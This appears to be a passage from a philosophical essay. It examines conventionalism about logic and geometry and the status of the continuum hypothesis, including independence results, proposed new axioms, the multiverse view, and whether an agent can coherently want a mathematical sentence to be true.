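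The inhabitants' choice of axioms doesn't change any reading on their instruments. An inhabitant who adopts Euclid's axioms has to add the shrinking to his physics, and a triangle of rulers that failed to close before will still fail to close.

Warren's *Logical Conventionalism* says that Poincaré and David Hilbert took the axioms of geometry to be implicit definitions. An explicit definition explains a new word using old ones, whereas an implicit definition stipulates that certain sentences containing the word are true, and the word then means whatever makes them true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, Hilbert told the logician Gottlob Frege that calling his axioms "characteristic conditions" instead would be a pure formality.

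Rudolf Carnap extended the idea to all of logic and mathematics in 1934. Under his principle of tolerance, anyone may build any form of language, as long as they state its rules. Koellner (2022), in *Carnap on the Foundations of Logic and Mathematics*, quotes him as saying that we may choose any postulates and rules arbitrarily, and that this choice settles what the logical symbols mean. Disputes about which axioms are correct then disappear, and only questions about what follows from each choice remain. Carnap applied this view even to the axiom of choice, which guarantees that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. He proved that the axiom counts as true by the rules of one of his systems, but the proof used a version of the same axiom. He said that the proof didn't show the axiom to be true, and that whether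 to admit it was a matter of choice.

Koellner points out that the same reasoning covers very simple statements about numbers. An agent could then make "T is inconsistent" true by adopting it, even though a machine searching for a contradiction in T would keep running as before. Carnap can reply that the agent's word "number" has changed its meaning, so the sentence it adopted isn't about the machine's steps. This saves the principle of tolerance, but Carnap must then admit that the agent has changed the subject.

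### Warren's version

Jared Warren's *Shadows of Syntax* (2020) is the first book-length defence of conventionalism about both logic and mathematics. Warren, who had earlier questioned with Waxman how our number words get a determinate meaning, takes conventions to be the rules of inference that people actually follow, mostly without ever having stated them. On this view, a decree does not by itself create a convention. If I announce that "dog" means cat but go on using the word as before, its meaning doesn't change.

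On Warren's view, any rules that speakers really follow are automatically valid in their language, and whatever they can prove by those rules from no premises is true. There is no further question of whether the rules match an independent logical reality. Sider notes in *Warren's Conventionalism*, a teaching handout on Warren's book, that Warren also treats the axioms of Peano arithmetic as rules that are valid because people use them.

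The philosopher Arthur Prior offered a famous counterexample to views of this kind in 1960. He introduced a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B"; from "A tonk B", infer B. Together they let anyone infer anything from anything. Nearly all philosophers who think that rules give logical words their meaning have responded by restricting which rules can do so, but Warren doesn't. He says that if people really followed the tonk rules, every sentence of their language would be true but would carry no information, and the language would be useless.

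An agent that wanted certain sentences to be true could, in principle, satisfy all its goals by learning a language that contains the connective tonk. Warren can accept that those sentences would then all be true but deny that the agent had got anything it used to want, because none of the sentences would mean what it did before.

### Quine and Gödel

Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, explained more clearly than most conventionalists how truth by decree would work. Euclid's geometry can be based on a set of postulates whose only undefined words are "sphere" and "includes". If we treat those words as meaningless marks and declare the postulates true, the words acquire a meaning, and all the theorems become true as well because they follow from the postulates by logic. Anyone who objects can be told that they are using the words differently.

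But Quine noticed that the method also works outside mathematics. One could declare the general principles about "later than" true, then those about "body" or "mass", and so make as much of physics true by convention as one liked. So the fact that we could set up geometry this way doesn't show that geometry is special. Quine also remarked that only the wish to go on speaking our mother tongue stops us from marking "It is always cold on Thursday" as true. An agent that wanted a frozen lake for skating on Thursdays could mark that sentence true, but doing so wouldn't change the lake.

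Warren answers that the colour of snow, as well as our rules, helps determine whether "snow is white" is true, while nothing besides our rules helps determine logical truths. If that is right, the skater's mistake has no counterpart in mathematics, because there are no mathematical facts beyond our rules to be wrong about. A Platonist would say that there are such facts, and Quine's comparison can't settle the disagreement. It does show that adopting a sentence gets an agent what it wants only if what it wants depends on nothing beyond its rules.

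Quine's better-known objection is a regress. There are infinitely many logical truths, so nobody could declare them true one at a time. General declarations such as "every sentence of this form is true" would cover them all, but applying one to a particular sentence takes a logical inference, which is what the conventions were supposed to supply. Quine saw that one could avoid the regress by saying that we follow the conventions before we formulate them. He worried that calling logical truths conventions would then add nothing to saying that we firmly believe them. Warren avoids the regress in this way and thinks that the word "convention" does add something, because he thinks there is a good scientific account of what it is to follow a rule of inference. His reply does avoid the regress, but it is only as good as that account.

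Gödel raised a different objection in a draft that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Philosophical Argument About the Content of Mathematics* discusses. He granted that well-chosen rules could yield the same sentences as mathematical insight does. But engineers apply mathematics to the laws of elasticity to calculate how much weight a bridge will carry, and he thought it foolish to expect arbitrary rules to give the right answer. The rules must at least be consistent, and proving that they are requires mathematics as powerful as the mathematics they were meant to replace.

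One could rely instead on the long record of mathematics without contradictions, a possibility that Gödel himself mentioned. Warren could reply more radically that consistency isn't a condition of truth, since on his view even the tonk rules are valid for those who follow them. Gödel's argument still damages any attempt to justify mathematics by calling it convention. It also matters to an agent that wants a bridge to hold, because adopting rules that make "this bridge will hold" provable doesn't increase the load the steel can carry.

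### What a decision can fix

Brett Topey writes in *Linguistic convention and worldly fact* (2019) that philosophers now widely consider truth by convention absurd, largely because of one argument. Boghossian gives a version of it in *Analyticity Reconsidered* (1996). A sentence is true if and only if, for some *p*, it means that *p*, and *p*. Our decisions can make the sentence mean that *p*, but it's much harder to see how they could make *p* the case. "Either snow is white or it isn't" expresses something that was surely the case before anyone gave the sentence a meaning, and would have been the case if nobody ever had.

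Suppose an agent uses "line" for the lines of the hyperbolic disc and wants it to be true that exactly one parallel to a line passes through each point off that line. It adopts the parallel postulate and gradually brings the rest of its usage into agreement, until "line" means a line in Euclid's plane. The sentence is now true, but the agent wanted something to be true of the disc, where infinitely many parallels still pass through each such point. If the agent instead adopts the postulate but keeps drawing chords in the disc and calling them lines, the word probably hasn't changed its meaning, and the agent just has a false belief.

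Warren denies that Boghossian's argument works against conventionalism. He says the two sides of the definition of truth may be equivalent, but what explains one needn't explain the other. For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, but the colour of snow explains why the sentence is true, not the other way round. So on his view our rules can explain why a logical sentence is true without creating any fact. Sider doubts that this is enough, because a conventionalist surely also wants to explain why snow is either white or not white. Warren's reply seems to leave that unexplained, unless one accepts his further view that logical facts are only projections of our language and need no other explanation.

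*Eternal Truth by Convention* addresses Boghossian's objection that conventional truths would become true only when somebody laid them down. It draws on Wittgenstein to argue that some conventions can count as timelessly true. Similarly, the calendar that Pope Gregory introduced in 1582 also gives dates to battles fought centuries earlier.

None of these replies helps the agent with the disc, and Warren wouldn't want them to. He says that if we had spoken differently, the law of non-contradiction wouldn't have been false, but the same words would have expressed something else. He also warns against the "translation mistake" of assuming that a sentence keeps its meaning when people change the rules for using it. The agent makes this mistake if it thinks it has achieved its goal. Translated into the new language, the old goal is about parallels in the hyperbolic disc, and it is still unfulfilled.

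The conventionalist has a much stronger case when the agent's words had no settled meaning before it adopted the axiom. An agent might have only ever used "line" according to Euclid's other axioms, without tying the word to a particular surface or to physical things such as rulers and light rays. If rules are the only source of mathematical truth, the postulate is neither true nor false in this agent's language before the agent adopts it. Adopting it makes it true without discarding any earlier meaning.

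Warren compares explanations in logic with explanations in fiction, where "because J. K. Rowling wrote it that way" is one good answer to why Harry Potter was invited to Hogwarts. The comparison is useful here too. An author who hasn't finished a novel can make it true that the hero survives by writing that he does. If a reader dislikes the ending of a finished novel and writes a different one, the hero still dies in the original. The agent with the unsettled word is like the author, and the charge of wireheading doesn't apply to it, because only its own decision determines whether its verdict is correct.

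Clarke-Doane would describe the same event differently. On the pluralist view he favours, Carnap was wrong to think that we can create mathematical reality by laying down principles. Euclid's plane and the hyperbolic disc both existed already, and by adopting the postulate the agent only picks which one it will talk about. Whether adopting the postulate creates a geometry or picks one out, the opposite axiom would have been just as easy to adopt and just as correct. So before adopting either, the agent can't have wanted more than to proceed with one axiom rather than the other, and adopting one achieves that.

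Few words are as unsettled as this, and an agent can't always decide for itself whether a word's meaning is unsettled. If someone else gave the agent its goal, that person's usage counts. If a landowner asks for a triangular plot with a right angle at one corner, an 80° corner doesn't meet his request just because his surveyor has started calling 80° a "right angle".

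## The continuum hypothesis if there is one universe of sets

If there is only one universe of sets, the continuum hypothesis (CH) is either true or false, and an agent that wants it to be true can't change which. The agent also doesn't have to specify which universe it means, whereas an agent that wants the parallel postulate to be true has to specify which lines it means. Goodstein's theorem is also either true or false, but it has a proof that convinces nearly everyone who follows it. Nobody has found a comparable argument for or against CH since Georg Cantor proposed it in 1878.

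### Sizes of infinite sets

Nautilus' *The Deepest Uncertainty* uses goats and trees to explain how to compare sizes. If six goats are tethered to six trees, one to each, there are as many goats as trees. With eight trees, two are always left without a goat. The same test works for infinite collections. Pairing 1 with 5, 2 with 10, 3 with 15 and so on gives every whole number its own multiple of five and leaves no multiple unpaired. The two collections therefore have the same size, even though one contains the other.

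Cantor discovered that there are more real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, than whole numbers. There are as many real numbers as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so it is enough to show that no list contains all such sequences. *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2020) uses the example of a list that begins 0000…, 0101…, 1100…, 1000…. Taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on gives 0100…, and changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0 gives 1011…. This new sequence differs from the first sequence in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on, so it is not on the list.

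The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The size of the set of real numbers is called the continuum. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no size lies between ℵ₀ and the continuum, so every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers. Given the axiom of choice, CH is equivalent to the continuum being ℵ₁.

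No familiar set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis. The fractions have size ℵ₀, and any interval, however short, has the size of the whole line. In 1916 Felix Hausdorff and Pavel Alexandrov proved that no set built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and combining countably many sets (at most as many as there are whole numbers) has an intermediate size, so a counterexample would have to be much harder to describe.

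### Why the usual axioms leave CH open

Gödel's 1938 proof builds the constructible universe, L, in stages, starting with no sets and adding at each stage only those that can be defined from the sets already present. All the axioms of ZFC hold in L. CH holds there too, because in L there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers. If ZFC refuted CH, CH would fail in L, so ZFC doesn't refute CH, provided that ZFC is consistent.

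In 1963 Cohen used a method called forcing, which adds real numbers to a model of ZFC, to make the continuum hypothesis false. If ZFC is consistent, it has a model that contains only countably many sets. The real numbers in this model are still uncountable in the model's sense, because the list of them exists only outside the model. Since the model has only countably many real numbers, it lacks many others. Cohen added ℵ₂ of these (ℵ₂ as defined in the model), choosing them so that the axioms still hold and infinite sizes that were different in the old model remain different.

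In this proof, Cohen added so many new real numbers that the ℵ₁ old ones became a set of intermediate size. Aaronson writes that he misunderstood the proof from the age of about 16, assuming that Cohen had inserted a new set of intermediate size. This method can make the continuum ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₁₇ or almost any other infinite size, but not ℵ₀ or ℵ<sub>ω</sub>, the first size after all the ℵs with whole-number subscripts.

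Gödel hoped that stronger axioms would settle the continuum hypothesis (CH), and large cardinal axioms were the obvious candidates. They assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. They prove many arithmetical sentences that ZFC cannot, including the consistency of ZFC. In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that the usual large cardinal axioms leave CH open. Forcing can make CH true or false by adding sets that are tiny compared with a large cardinal, and the cardinal stays large when they are added. According to *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (Hoek 2020), every large cardinal axiom tried so far has left CH undecided, and general methods exist for showing the same of new ones.

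### No computation favours either side

ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH prove exactly the same arithmetical sentences. Arithmetical sentences are those that quantify only over whole numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the claim that a certain program never halts.

The constructions of Gödel and Cohen change which sets of whole numbers exist but not the whole numbers. Suppose that ZFC with CH proves an arithmetical sentence A, and take any model M of ZFC. The constructible sets inside M form a model of ZFC in which CH holds, so A holds there. That model has the same whole numbers as M, so A also holds in M. Since A holds in every model of ZFC, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that ZFC proves A without CH.

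The same argument works for the negation, with forcing in place of L. Forcing turns any countable model of ZFC into a model with the same whole numbers in which CH fails. If ZFC with the negation of CH proves A, then A holds in every countable model of ZFC. That is enough, because any sentence that fails in some model of ZFC also fails in a countable one. (The two theories do disagree about some sentences that concern real numbers. If CH fails, for instance, then some real number lies outside L.)

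Adopting CH adds no predictions about machines to those that ZFC already makes. An agent that adopts CH when it is false is therefore much better off than the agent that wrongly adopted "T is inconsistent" and waited forever for a machine to halt. If the agent that adopted CH ever loses a bet on whether a program halts, the mistake is in ZFC or in the agent's arithmetic.

Joseph Shipman (2022) extends the point from computation to physics in *Meta-metamathematics*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He asks what could persuade people who hold conflicting axioms. Aliens with stronger axioms than ours might take the consistency of certain large cardinals as established, and learning this would tell us something new about arithmetic. Aliens who believed that all sets are constructible could tell us nothing new of this kind. Shipman proposes that no physical experiment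 could provide persuasive evidence about a set-theoretic statement that isn't absolute (roughly, one whose truth value can differ between models with the same whole numbers). People who agreed about physics but disagreed about CH could then never settle the matter by any physical process, and he compares their disagreement to a religious dispute.

Shipman proposes this for discussion without proving it. It is easy to defend for theories whose predictions a computer can calculate. An experiment produces a finite record of readings, so whether such a theory predicts a given record is an arithmetical question. The two sides agree about which arithmetical statements can be proved. But scientists also accept claims because they best explain the success of a whole practice, and Hoek argues against CH in this way.

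### An argument from a spinning wheel

Hoek asks us to imagine a spinner with a pointer that can stop at any angle. He makes four assumptions about its chances:

- The pointer always stops at exactly one angle.
- No single angle has a positive chance.
- Every set of angles has some chance, possibly zero, of containing the angle at which the pointer stops.
- The chances of countably many sets that don't overlap add up.

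Stanisław Ulam proved in 1930 that these can't all hold if CH is true. Under CH, the angles have an order in which each has only countably many before it. For every angle *y*, number the angles before it with different whole numbers. Let A(*x*, *n*) be the set of angles *y* that come after *x* and give *x* the number *n*.

For any angle *x*, only countably many angles do not come after *x*, and together they have chance 0. All the others belong to A(*x*, *n*) for some *n*, so at least one of these sets must have a positive chance. There are uncountably many angles *x* but only countably many numbers, so some *n* gives a positive chance for uncountably many *x*. For that *n* the sets A(*x*, *n*) don't overlap, because each *y* gives the number *n* to at most one angle. But among sets that don't overlap, at most two can have a chance of ½ or more, at most three can have a chance of ⅓ or more,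 and so on. So only countably many can have a positive chance, which is a contradiction.

If Hoek's assumptions are right, CH is false, and the continuum is larger than ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and a great many sizes after them. The third assumption is the contentious one. Standard probability theory assigns chances only to certain well-behaved sets, called measurable sets. Hoek regards this restriction as a convenience and argues that the success of statistical reasoning in science is best explained if every proposition about the outcome has a chance.

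*Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?* (Li 2025) replies that statistics works just as well if one ignores the other sets. It also objects that Ulam's proof needs the axiom of choice, for instance to number the predecessors of every angle at once. Solovay found a model without the full axiom of choice in which every set of angles is measurable and every uncountable set of real numbers can be paired off one-to-one with the set of all real numbers. Nothing about a spinner shows that the physical points on its rim belong to a universe where the axiom of choice holds.

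Hoek could answer that he takes ZFC for granted, as most mathematicians do. His conclusion would still follow, but from physics and the axiom of choice together. No particular spin supports the third assumption, since the readings would look the same if some sets had no chance assigned to them. Shipman's proposal therefore still stands as a claim about experiments, and Hoek's case depends on how good an explanation the third assumption provides.

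### Reasons to think that CH is true or false anyway

In a 1947 essay, expanded in 1964, Gödel gave a reason to think there is a fact about CH even if no observation bears on it. If the concepts of set theory describe a well-determined reality, CH must be either true or false in it. The known axioms don't settle CH, but that would then show only that they describe this reality incompletely. He suspected that CH was false because he found some of its consequences implausible, and he called for new axioms.

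In the expanded version Gödel rejected the suggestion that an independence proof would make the question meaningless, as had happened with the parallel postulate, because he thought the two cases were very different. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel gave a precise reason, using second-order logic. Ernst Zermelo had shown in 1930 that any two models of the second-order axioms of set theory match, except that one may continue further up than the other. CH concerns only the lowest infinite levels, which contain the whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, and sets of those sets. So it has the same truth value in every such model, and either CH or its negation follows from the second-order axioms. The second-order versions of Euclid's other axioms don't settle the parallel postulate, because they hold both in the plane, where it is true, and in the hyperbolic disc, where it is false.

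Kreisel's argument doesn't tell us whether the second-order axioms imply CH or its negation. It also takes the notion of "all subsets" for granted, just as the second-order account of the numbers takes "all properties" for granted. A mathematician living inside L would conclude that the second-order axioms imply CH, while one living inside Cohen's model would conclude that they imply its negation. Anyone who accepts that "all sets of real numbers" is determinate should accept that CH is determinate too, but the argument gives no reason to accept this to someone who doubts that "all sets of real numbers" is determinate.

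Solomon Feferman and Donald Martin doubted that our concept of set is clear enough to give CH a truth value of its own. Neither doubted that ordinary axioms are determinate, or that CH is true in some models and false in others. Clarke-Doane compares their worry to wondering whether a man with a borderline number of hairs is bald. Martin wrote in 1976 that the case for this doubt would grow stronger as long as nobody found a new axiom that decided CH.

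Feferman later devised a test for whether a sentence is definite. He set up a theory that contains the set of all real numbers but does not assume that there is a set of all sets of real numbers. The theory assumes "P or not P" only if P is about the members of sets already given, and a sentence counts as definite if the theory can prove "P or not P" for it. Feferman conjectured that CH would fail the test, and Michael Rathjen proved this in 2016. The result depends heavily on leaving out the set of all sets of real numbers. If we add that set, as a Platonist will, CH concerns only given sets and passes at once.

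### Woodin's two answers

The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin has argued for both answers at different times. Around 2000 he argued that CH is false. Forcing can change the answers to many questions about subsets of a set of size ℵ₁, including CH. Woodin looked for axioms that would settle all such questions in a way that forcing couldn't undo. He called this approach compelling in an abstract for the Fields Institute's *Coxeter Lecture Series*. He proved, assuming an unproved conjecture about a stronger logic, that any axioms of this kind imply that CH is false. One candidate, the star axiom, implies that the continuum is ℵ₂.

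Since about 2010 Woodin has worked towards the opposite conclusion, that CH is true. The universe L answers nearly every question about sets, including CH, but the largest large cardinals can't exist in it. According to *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* (2025), Woodin sees no reason to rule those cardinals out, so he is trying to find a universe like L that can contain them. He calls it Ultimate L, and the axiom that every set belongs to it implies CH. *On (Σ²₁)ᵘᴮ Absoluteness Between V and HOD* (2025) defines the axiom by two conditions. There must be an endless supply of certain large cardinals, and every true sentence of a certain broad form must hold in some member of a family of universes that resemble L, each built from a well-behaved set of real numbers.

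A universe in which every question has an answer is attractive to work in, but it may not be the actual one. Blue, in *What is it to be a solution to Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, quotes Lingamneni's objection that on this method "any answer will do". Number theorists must accept that the Riemann hypothesis could be false, however inconvenient that would be, and Lingamneni thinks that nothing constrains Woodin's programme in the same way. Blue defends the programme. He follows the philosopher William Tait in holding that proof is the criterion of truth in mathematics, so there is no separate structure to check the axioms against. But Blue agrees with Lingamneni that a solution to CH must be discovered and can't depend on anyone's preferences, and he leaves open whether there is one.

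His list of proposed solutions also includes forcing axioms, which require the universe to already contain many of the sets that forcing could add. The strongest is Martin's maximum. Clarke-Doane mentions another group of proposals, due to Matthew Foreman, that modify large cardinal axioms using forcing.

| Proposal | Size of the continuum | CH |
|---|---|---|
| All sets are in L | ℵ₁ | True |
| All sets are in Ultimate L | ℵ₁ | True |
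| Foreman's axioms | ℵ₁ | True |
| Martin's maximum | ℵ₂ | False |
| Woodin's star axiom | ℵ₂ | False |
| Hoek's four assumptions | Far above ℵ₂ | False |

Recent work has narrowed the choices a little, but no proposal has general acceptance. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler published a proof that a strengthened form of Martin's maximum implies the star axiom, which connected two approaches that had both led to ℵ₂. *Compactness for small cardinals in mathematics* (2025) describes a family of axioms that leave three options for the size of the continuum: ℵ₁, ℵ₂ or a size so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) calls the Ultimate L axiom a compelling candidate but describes the search for good axioms as open. In *Forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2026), a survey for the International Congress of Mathematicians, Asperó and Schindler write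 that the problem "has recently seen a revival".

### Wanting CH to be true

Suppose that the Platonists are right and CH is determinate. A goal that CH be true is then meaningful, but it never favours one action over another. If the agent thinks CH has a 40% chance of being true and would value that at 100, the goal adds 40 to the expected value of every action, so it makes no difference when the agent compares them.

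What the agent believes about CH can still matter if another of its goals depends on whether CH is true. Imagine a set theorist who cares only about proving theorems that hold in the actual universe of sets. She could prove either 10 theorems that assume CH or 20 that assume its negation. If she thinks CH is 60% likely, the expected value is 6 theorems for the first plan and 8 for the second, so she should choose the second. If she could find out beforehand whether CH is true, she would expect to prove 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so finding out is worth up to 6 theorems to her.

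Now suppose she would like CH to be true and adopts it as an axiom. She becomes certain of it and takes the first plan, which she previously estimated would lose her 2 theorems. She has changed only her own beliefs, as an agent would by adopting a false axiom about a machine. Running that machine for long enough could have revealed the mistake, but there is no such machine to run for CH.

Someone could also bet on CH, although it isn't clear how anyone would settle the bet. A workable bet would have to be about something else, such as whether most set theorists will, by 2050, accept an axiom that implies CH. Someone who made that bet would have a reason to write persuasive articles in favour of CH. The articles wouldn't help someone who only wants CH to be true, because the number of people who believe it doesn't affect the sizes of sets.

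### Necessary truths in decision theory

The influential theory in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) makes it hard even to describe someone who wants CH to be true. In this theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by each world's probability given the proposition. To want something is, roughly, to value it above the status quo, whose value is the probability-weighted average over all worlds.

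Suppose a picnic is worth 8 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, and the chance of rain is ¼. The status quo is then worth 6, the picnic's expected value. "It will be dry" is worth 8, which is more than the status quo, so the picnickers want it. "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every world, so it is worth exactly 6, the same as the status quo, and nobody can want it.

Most philosophers think that mathematical truths hold in every possible world. If CH is true, then on this theory it is the same proposition as "2 + 2 = 4", so it is also worth 6. If CH is false, there are no worlds to average over, so the calculation gives 0 divided by 0 and CH has no value. Either way, the theory implies that nobody can want CH to be true. Yet Cantor spent decades trying to prove CH and presumably hoped it was true.

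One response is to deny that mathematical truths are necessary, as Field and Mark Balaguer do, according to Clarke-Doane. CH could then be true in some worlds and false in others, and its value could be above 6. The hope would make sense, but the agent would still have no way to fulfill it, since people have no more influence over sets if sets could have been different.

### Wanting the sentence to be true

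The philosopher Robert Stalnaker faced a similar problem about belief, because he held that a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. It seems to follow that nobody could doubt a mathematical truth. In *Inquiry* (1984) he replied that someone who doubts one is really unsure what a sentence expresses. The sentence "no set of real numbers has an intermediate size" could have meant something else, so it expresses a truth in some worlds and a falsehood in others. If we extend his reply from doubting to wanting, Cantor wanted that sentence to express a truth, and Jeffrey's theory can accommodate this.

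The problem is that an agent can now satisfy the desire by changing what words mean. Suppose CH is false, and an agent persuades everyone to use "set" and "real number" only for the sets and real numbers in L. The sentence CH then expresses a truth, but sets of intermediate size still exist, just as the hyperbolic disc still had many parallels after an agent changed the meaning of "line".

We could prevent this by fixing a date. The agent might want the sentence to have expressed a truth as mathematicians used it in 1878. It can't change that now, so on this version, as on the Platonist's view, no action will help. But the desire is still about words, because it would have been satisfied if Cantor had used "set" only for constructible sets, and Cantor was not hoping for that.

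Cantor also understood his own words as well as anyone, so it is odd to describe his uncertainty as being about what they meant. Stalnaker can reply that someone may know what each word means and how to combine them without seeing which proposition the sentence expresses, because working that out can take a lot of mathematics. That may be a fair description of ignorance, but it is less convincing as an account of hope, because Cantor's hope seems to be about real numbers however he would have worded it.

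### Attaching value to propositions directly

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, proposes modelling an agent's values without complete descriptions of the universe. Usually, those values are modelled as a function that takes such a description and returns a number, and the value of any other proposition is an average of these numbers. Demski adds that people often expect a computer to be able to calculate the function. This requirement rules out some simple preferences. Suppose you get 10 if you ever press a certain button and −10 if you never do. No program could calculate your utility from a complete history in which you never press the button, because however much of the history it had checked, you might still press it later.

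Demski takes up a version of Jeffrey's theory, developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which values attach directly to propositions. These values need only be coherent, meaning that the value of a proposition is the weighted average of the values of the cases into which it divides. Demski doesn't discuss CH, but the approach suits it well if we count two sentences as the same proposition only when the agent's axioms prove them equivalent. An agent that reasons from ZFC can't prove or refute CH, so for that agent CH is neither certain nor impossible. It might give CH a probability of ½, a value of 10 if true and a value of 2 if false. The status quo is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, and the agent wants CH to be true in the same sense in which the picnickers want a dry day.

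The probabilities could come from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. It requires that no gambler with limited computing power could make unlimited profits by betting against the probabilities while risking only a limited amount. If a reasoner uses this method and starts from ZFC, its probability for CH never settles at 0 or 1. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it doesn't bring the reasoner closer to the truth about CH.

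One reviewer of Demski's post objected that it doesn't specify what language the agent's propositions are in or how the agent should revise their values as it learns. The first objection is weaker for CH than it would be for people or tables, because the language of set theory is already available. The second is more serious, because adopting an axiom changes which propositions count as certain. Before the agent adopts CH, it has no reason to think that doing so will make CH likelier, so it values adopting the axiom at 6, the same as doing nothing. After adopting CH, it gives CH probability 1 and values its situation at 10. It also no longer wants CH to be true, because a proposition the agent is certain of has the same value as the status quo.

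## The continuum hypothesis if there are many universes of sets, or only proofs

If there is one universe of sets, an agent that wants CH to be true wants something definite that it can't influence. On the multiverse view, CH holds in some universes and fails in others, so the agent has to say which universes it cares about, just as someone who wants the parallel postulate to be true has to say which lines they mean. Formalists recognise no universes, so on their view the agent can only want CH to be provable from some list of axioms.

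### A switch in every universe

In the best-known defence of the multiverse view, *The set-theoretic multiverse*, the set theorist Joel David Hamkins (2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. He thinks all these universes exist in the same sense in which a Platonist thinks the one universe exists, so he doesn't regard his view as a kind of formalism.

Gödel and Cohen showed that CH holds in some models and fails in others. Hamkins relies on a stronger theorem, that every universe has a larger one in which CH is true and another larger one in which it is false. Forcing can make CH false by adding new real numbers, as in Cohen's proof. It can make CH true without adding any real numbers, by adding new pairings between sets of them. Suppose that a universe has ℵ₂ real numbers, and that X is a set of ℵ₁ of them. No pairing in this universe matches the members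 of X with all the real numbers, so X has an intermediate size. The larger universe has the same real numbers but contains such a pairing, so X is now the same size as the set of all real numbers. The same happens to every other set of intermediate size.

The theorem applies again to each new universe, so forcing can alternately make CH true and false forever, in larger and larger universes. Hamkins compares CH to a light switch, but unlike flipping a switch, forcing leaves the old universe unchanged and moves to a different one.

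Someone who believes in a single universe will say there is nothing outside it for forcing to add. Hamkins replies that people once said something similar about the square root of −1, which doesn't exist among the real numbers. Mathematicians calculated with it anyway, later learned to represent complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, and eventually accepted them. Set theorists likewise calculate with larger universes, and they can simulate them inside the one they start from, though less perfectly. Hamkins grants that set theory can't prove that the larger universes exist, but he thinks their existence best explains what set theorists experience when they work with them. A good enough simulation would give them the same experience, though, and Hamkins accepts that the universe view is coherent.

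### Why Hamkins thinks nobody will settle CH with an axiom

Hamkins thinks CH is already answered by set theorists' detailed knowledge of where it holds, where it fails and how to get from one kind of universe to the other. He also argues that what he calls the "dream solution", which people used to hope for, is now impossible. In that solution, someone would find a principle about sets that everyone recognised as obviously true, then prove that it implied CH or its negation.

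Chris Freiling tried something like this in 1986. Suppose that a rule assigns a countable set of real numbers to every real number, and that we throw two darts at the real line, one after the other. Once the first dart has landed at *x*, the second will almost certainly miss the set assigned to *x*. The order of the throws shouldn't matter, so the first dart should almost certainly miss the set assigned to the number the second one hits. Freiling's axiom of symmetry makes the weaker claim that, for any such rule, there are two numbers neither of which is in the set assigned to the other.

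The axiom is equivalent to the negation of CH. If CH is true, the real numbers have an order in which each has only countably many before it. Assign to each number the set containing itself and all the numbers before it. Of any two numbers, one comes before the other and so is in the other's set, which means the axiom fails. If CH is false, take any ℵ₁ real numbers. The sets assigned to them contain at most ℵ₁ numbers in total, so some number *y* is in none of them. The set assigned to *y* is countable, so it must miss one of the ℵ₁ numbers we took. Neither that number nor *y* is in the other's set, so the axiom holds.

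Hardly anyone accepted this as a refutation of CH. Mathematicians objected that Freiling's intuition about darts assumes that certain sets are measurable, which is also the contentious point in Hoek's argument about the spinner. Hamkins thinks they had too much experience with badly behaved sets to trust the intuition. He expects the same reaction to any other principle proposed to settle CH, because mathematicians have worked in universes where CH holds and in universes where it fails, and found nothing wrong with either. Once they learn that a principle rules out one kind, he says, they will stop finding it obvious. He compares it to being told of an obvious principle which implies that midtown Manhattan, where he lives, doesn't exist.

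Familiarity is weaker evidence than this suggests. Logicians are also familiar with models of arithmetic in which "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" holds, and few have come to doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent. One of Hamkins's own examples also weakens his argument. Many mathematicians find it obvious that a larger set must have more subsets than a smaller one. Set theorists reject this as an axiom because they know many universes in which it fails, including Cohen's original one, where a set of size ℵ₀ has as many subsets as a set of size ℵ₁. Hamkins suggests that if the principle had been on the standard list from the start, we might now regard those universes as strange. If so, the feeling that a universe is legitimate depends partly on the order in which people discovered things, and it is hard to see why that feeling should tell us what exists.

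### Four goals about CH in a multiverse

Suppose that Hamkins is right anyway. An agent that used to want CH to be true could now want any of several things.

| Goal | Value | What the agent can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| CH holds in every universe | 0 | Nothing |
| CH holds in at least one universe | 1 | Nothing, and it doesn't need to |
| CH holds in the universe the agent is talking about | 0 or 1 | Talk about another universe |
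| CH holds in a large weighted share of universes | None until someone supplies weights | Choose the weights |

The goals in the top two rows are clear but give the agent no reason to do anything. The goal about the universe under discussion does give it something to do. Hamkins describes adopting a concept of set as jumping inside its universe, and an agent in a universe where CH fails can always jump to one where it holds. Jumping achieves the goal if the agent only wanted to work with sets that obey CH. It doesn't if the agent wanted CH to hold of the sets it had been talking about, because those sets are all still in the old universe, where no new pairing has appeared.

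An agent that cares about all the universes might instead want CH to hold in as many as possible. There are infinitely many, so it can't just count them. CH can alternate between false and true along an endless series of universes, each an extension of the one before, so that it is true in half of the first thousand. But if one lists the same universes in another order, with two in which CH is false before each one in which it is true, the share becomes a third. Weighting them all equally doesn't help either, since infinitely many equal weights add up to zero or infinity.

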